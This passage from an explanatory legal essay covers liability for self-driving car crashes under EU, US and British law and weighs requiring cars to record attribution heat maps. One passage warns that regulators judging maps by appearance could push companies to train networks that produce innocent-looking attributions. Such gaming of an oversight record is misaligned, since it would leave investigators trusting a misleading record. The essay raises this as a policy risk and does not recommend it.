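Under the directive, claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But if a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by letting only the experts see the model.

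The court must also presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions is met:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

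In the imagined crash, the injured pedestrian might not need the model. If camera images show them crossing in plain view at no more than 5 km/h, the car failed the EU's performance standard for fully automated vehicles, whichever of the three accounts is true. The court should then presume a defect and probably a causal link.

#### What a company risks by keeping nothing

A company that has the images and refuses to disclose them risks a presumption that its car was defective. It is less clear whether a company that never kept the images faces the same risk, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at its disposal. If the law required the car to record them, the company has broken that requirement, but it may not count as a rule meant to prevent injuries. The claimant could still rely on the provision for cases that are excessively difficult to prove.

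An empty archive can also hurt the carmaker, because it could not show that the pedestrian had run into the road or that a supplier's brakes had responded late. Evidence about the brakes wouldn't reduce what the pedestrian receives, since each liable company may have to pay in full, but the carmaker could use it to try to recover the money from the supplier.

A claimant normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product reached the market. A company would therefore be wise to keep each version of its models, and hardware that can run it, for at least ten years.

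The directive's articles do not specify whether a court can order a company to compute an attribution it never recorded. They let the court require disclosed evidence in an "easily understandable" form. A company might then offer a heat map in place of the log, so a judge should ask for the underlying data as well.

The directive also lets a company escape liability if nobody, not just the company itself, could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Tests that remove or alter objects in recorded scenes are now common in research, so a carmaker would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered its network's weakness with bicycles. Member states may abolish this defence.

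#### The AI Act and a withdrawn proposal

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts in negligence cases order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a link between a company's fault and what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and did so that October. Negligence claims therefore depend on each country's own law.

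The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, but this duty does not apply directly to cars approved under EU vehicle law. Instead, the Commission must take it into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who analysed the original proposal for the Act, point out that the term "safety component" fits self-driving cars badly. In machinery law, it means a part that a machine can work without, such as an emergency stop, but almost every safety-relevant part of a self-driving car is also needed for driving.

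Even if the Commission copied the logging duty into vehicle law word for word, the duty would cover events, not attributions. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions applies to other uses, such as hiring and credit.

### Great Britain: the insurer pays first

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the victim of a self-driving car accident can usually claim from the car's insurer without proving a defect or negligence, if the car caused the accident while driving itself. The most important record is therefore the one showing whether the car was driving itself.

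The insurer can still dispute the claim by arguing that a person was driving or that the victim was partly to blame. It may also limit what it pays an insured owner who failed to install a safety-critical software update. Pattinson and colleagues wonder how courts would treat someone who hadn't noticed that an automatic update had failed, or who had installed the wrong version in good faith. A log of software versions would show which version was installed, but not whether the owner knew it was the wrong one.

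As in the roadworks case, an explanation matters more once the insurer has paid and tries to recover its money from whoever was responsible. An insurer with 50 similar claims can spread the cost of an expert across them, and may notice a pattern no single victim could see.

Britain's product liability law is less useful here than the EU's new directive. Pattinson and colleagues argue that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not cover AI, because it defines products as goods or electricity, so claimants would have to prove negligence instead. That may be too pessimistic when the software came installed in the car, since the car is clearly goods. The definition is a bigger problem for software delivered later over the air.

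In a negligence claim, the court looks at the manufacturer's conduct. The founding case, *Donoghue v Stevenson*, concerned a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. Pattinson and colleagues explain that the drinker would have lost if the factory had been clean and well run, even though the snail had made her ill. For a driving network, the equivalent evidence is how the company chose its training data, tested the model and responded to known failures, and a court can learn little about these from an attribution for one crash.

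The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and will make it a crime for the companies responsible to withhold safety information or give false information. It also provides for statutory inspectors, who can enter premises, seize evidence and demand information after an incident. Like the NTSB, they investigate to reduce risk rather than to assign blame. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of driverless taxi services from spring 2026 and put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

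If the imagined crash happened under each of these systems, the pedestrian would have to prove different things.

| Where | Who the pedestrian would claim from | What the pedestrian must show | Where an explanation of the model helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The company | A defect or negligence that caused the injury | Proving that a safer design was possible |
| European Union, new directive | The company | A defect, with presumptions to help | Rebutting a presumption, or deciding which supplier pays |
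| Great Britain | The insurer | The car caused the accident while driving itself | The insurer's later claim against the company |

### Should the law require recorded attributions?

A duty to record attributions might help even where the pedestrian can win without it. The car would store the scores before anyone knew there would be a lawsuit, so the company could not later choose the attribution method that made it look best. The record would also survive if the company lost its copy of the model or went out of business.

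Regulators could look for patterns across many incidents. Suppose that in 1,000 near misses, attribution scores were much lower for pedestrians pushing bicycles. Engineers could use that pattern to decide what to test, even though a single faint attribution map proves little. The case for recording attributions is stronger for end-to-end models because they leave investigators little else to examine.

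Most of the cost of recording attributions comes from computing them, since coarse maps take up little storage. With the computing times assumed earlier, explaining one output with even a plain gradient would use about a fifth of the time between frames, and explaining three would use three-fifths. Carmakers would have to fit faster chips or take computing power away from driving.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection. A coarse map reveals very little about a network's weights, and courts already have ways to keep evidence confidential. A large public collection of maps would be riskier, because an attacker could search it for patterns that distract the model. Privacy concerns apply more to the images than to the maps, but a map is hard to interpret without its image, so recording attributions for every near miss would mean keeping many more pictures of passers-by.

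A more serious worry is that officials and juries would trust the maps because the law required them. If regulators also judged companies by how sensible their maps looked, companies would have a reason to train networks to produce innocent-looking ones, and the rule could make the record less reliable. A required method might also be out of date within a few years, before regulators had approved a replacement.

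On balance, it makes more sense to require companies to keep the images and other inputs, together with every version of the model. An analyst can compute any attribution from those, but can't reconstruct the model from heat maps. Recorded attributions would still be useful for checking a replay, and a car could store them for just a few frames a second, which would answer much of the objection about cost.

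### Compensation without an explanation

A legislature that mainly wants victims to be paid has simpler options than regulating recorded attributions. One is strict liability, under which the operator pays for injuries its cars cause, whether or not anyone was at fault. German law holds the keeper of an ordinary car liable in much the same way, up to a maximum amount, and Britain's rule for insurers has a similar effect. The pedestrian in the imagined crash would be paid under any of the three accounts of what happened, without anyone having to decide between them first.

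Compensating victims would not make the next crash less likely unless someone also found the cause. Strict liability gives the operator a financial reason to look, but not always a sufficient one. If a model's weakness with bicycles led to five injuries a year at an average cost of €200,000, the operator would pay €1 million a year in compensation. If finding and repairing the weakness cost €3 million, the repair would take three years to pay for itself. A company that planned to replace the model in two years might keep paying compensation instead. These figures are invented, but they show why regulators need the power to investigate even when every victim has been compensated.

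Another option is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the company must show its car was not defective. The EU's presumptions partly do this. A victim would no longer need to explain the model, and the company would have a strong reason to keep good records. But the company would also have a reason to search for the explanation that suited it best, so the court would still need a way to check that explanation.

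Independent access to the model would help with both compensation and safety. A company could deposit each version with an approved laboratory before release, along with the software needed to run it. After a serious crash, the laboratory would run the stored inputs through the model and report the results to investigators and to both sides in any lawsuit. It could also test whether the company's fix worked on the images from the crash.

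Companies would object that a laboratory holding every manufacturer's models would attract thieves. An alternative is to leave the model on the company's computers and let an outside expert run the tests there under supervision. A checksum from the car's recorder would confirm that the company had supplied the right version. A law could set the terms for such examinations in advance. In *Benavides*, the two sides agreed on terms for examining the car's computer only after more than a year of argument, and with the only known copy marked for deletion.
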